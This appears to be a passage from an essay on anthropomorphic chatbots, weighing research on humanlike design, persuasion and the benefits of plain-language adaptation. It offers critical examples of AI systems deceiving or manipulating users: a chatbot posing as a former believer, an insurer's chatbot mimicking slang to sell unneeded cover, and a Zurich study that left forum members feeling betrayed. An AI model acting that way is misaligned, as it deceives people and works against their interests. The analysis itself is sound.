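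Some researchers would rather change the chatbots than label them. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, argue that recent models combine abilities that are dangerous together. The models write persuasively, appear empathetic without having any real empathy, infer a user's traits from text, and imitate human conversation convincingly. The researchers call this danger "anthropomorphic seduction" and ask whether developers should make the systems less human, in a passage that Bownds (2025) quotes in *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*.

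Their article for the University of Sydney argues against relying on companies to restrain themselves, since OpenAI has been making ChatGPT chattier and letting users choose its personality. They call for action on design, use and regulation. They also accept that the same abilities can do good, such as by countering conspiracy theories.

The Turing-test results support their claim about imitation. The evidence that a humanlike manner makes AI more persuasive is much weaker, and the warm Harborview assistant changed opinions less than the plain one. Making chatbots colder might therefore keep some people from getting attached to them or mistaking them for humans, but it might not make the chatbots less persuasive and could even make them more so.

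There is also a case for keeping some humanlike abilities. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues note in *All Too Human?* that humanlike design is often harmless, though emotional connections can lead users to rely too heavily on a chatbot or give up privacy. Humanlike agents can help people stick to medical treatment or practise a skill with a simulated partner. Changing register can also help people understand. A patient who doesn't know what "anticoagulant" means needs to hear "blood thinner", and a pupil may follow a physics explanation only when it drops the textbook phrasing. People in Buckley McMahon's pilot also found the matching chatbot easier to understand.

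A chatbot can do all this without pretending to have a childhood or to miss the user. Developers could keep the plain language and drop the invented feelings, which would preserve much of the benefit in clinics and classrooms. This would be harder for a companion chatbot, because the apparent affection is part of what its users want.

### When adaptation becomes manipulation

The same change of tone can be helpful or manipulative, depending on its purpose, whether the listener knows that purpose, and whether it serves the listener's interests. When a clinic's chatbot explains a prescription in a patient's everyday words, the purpose is obvious and the patient shares it. An insurer's chatbot that copies the patient's slang to win their trust and sell them cover they don't need has a hidden purpose that works against them.

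Disclosure alone doesn't make adaptation acceptable. A betting app could announce that it adjusts its tone to keep users playing and still harm someone who can't stop. A good cause isn't enough either. A chatbot that poses as a former believer to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory may leave them better informed, but it has still deceived them. The Zurich team believed its research served the public, but members of the forum still felt betrayed.

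The listener's interest can be hard to judge, since a smoker and a health agency may disagree about what is good for the smoker. Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether the listener would object if they knew exactly what the chatbot did and why. Many smokers would probably accept a chatbot that uses simple words, and fewer would accept one that imitates a dead relative, even if both helped them quit.

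Unplanned drift toward a user's wording is a harder case, because at first nobody intends anything by it. But if a company found that the drift increased sales of a product its customers tend to regret buying, and kept it for that reason, the company would then be using the drift to manipulate them, even if the replies hadn't changed.
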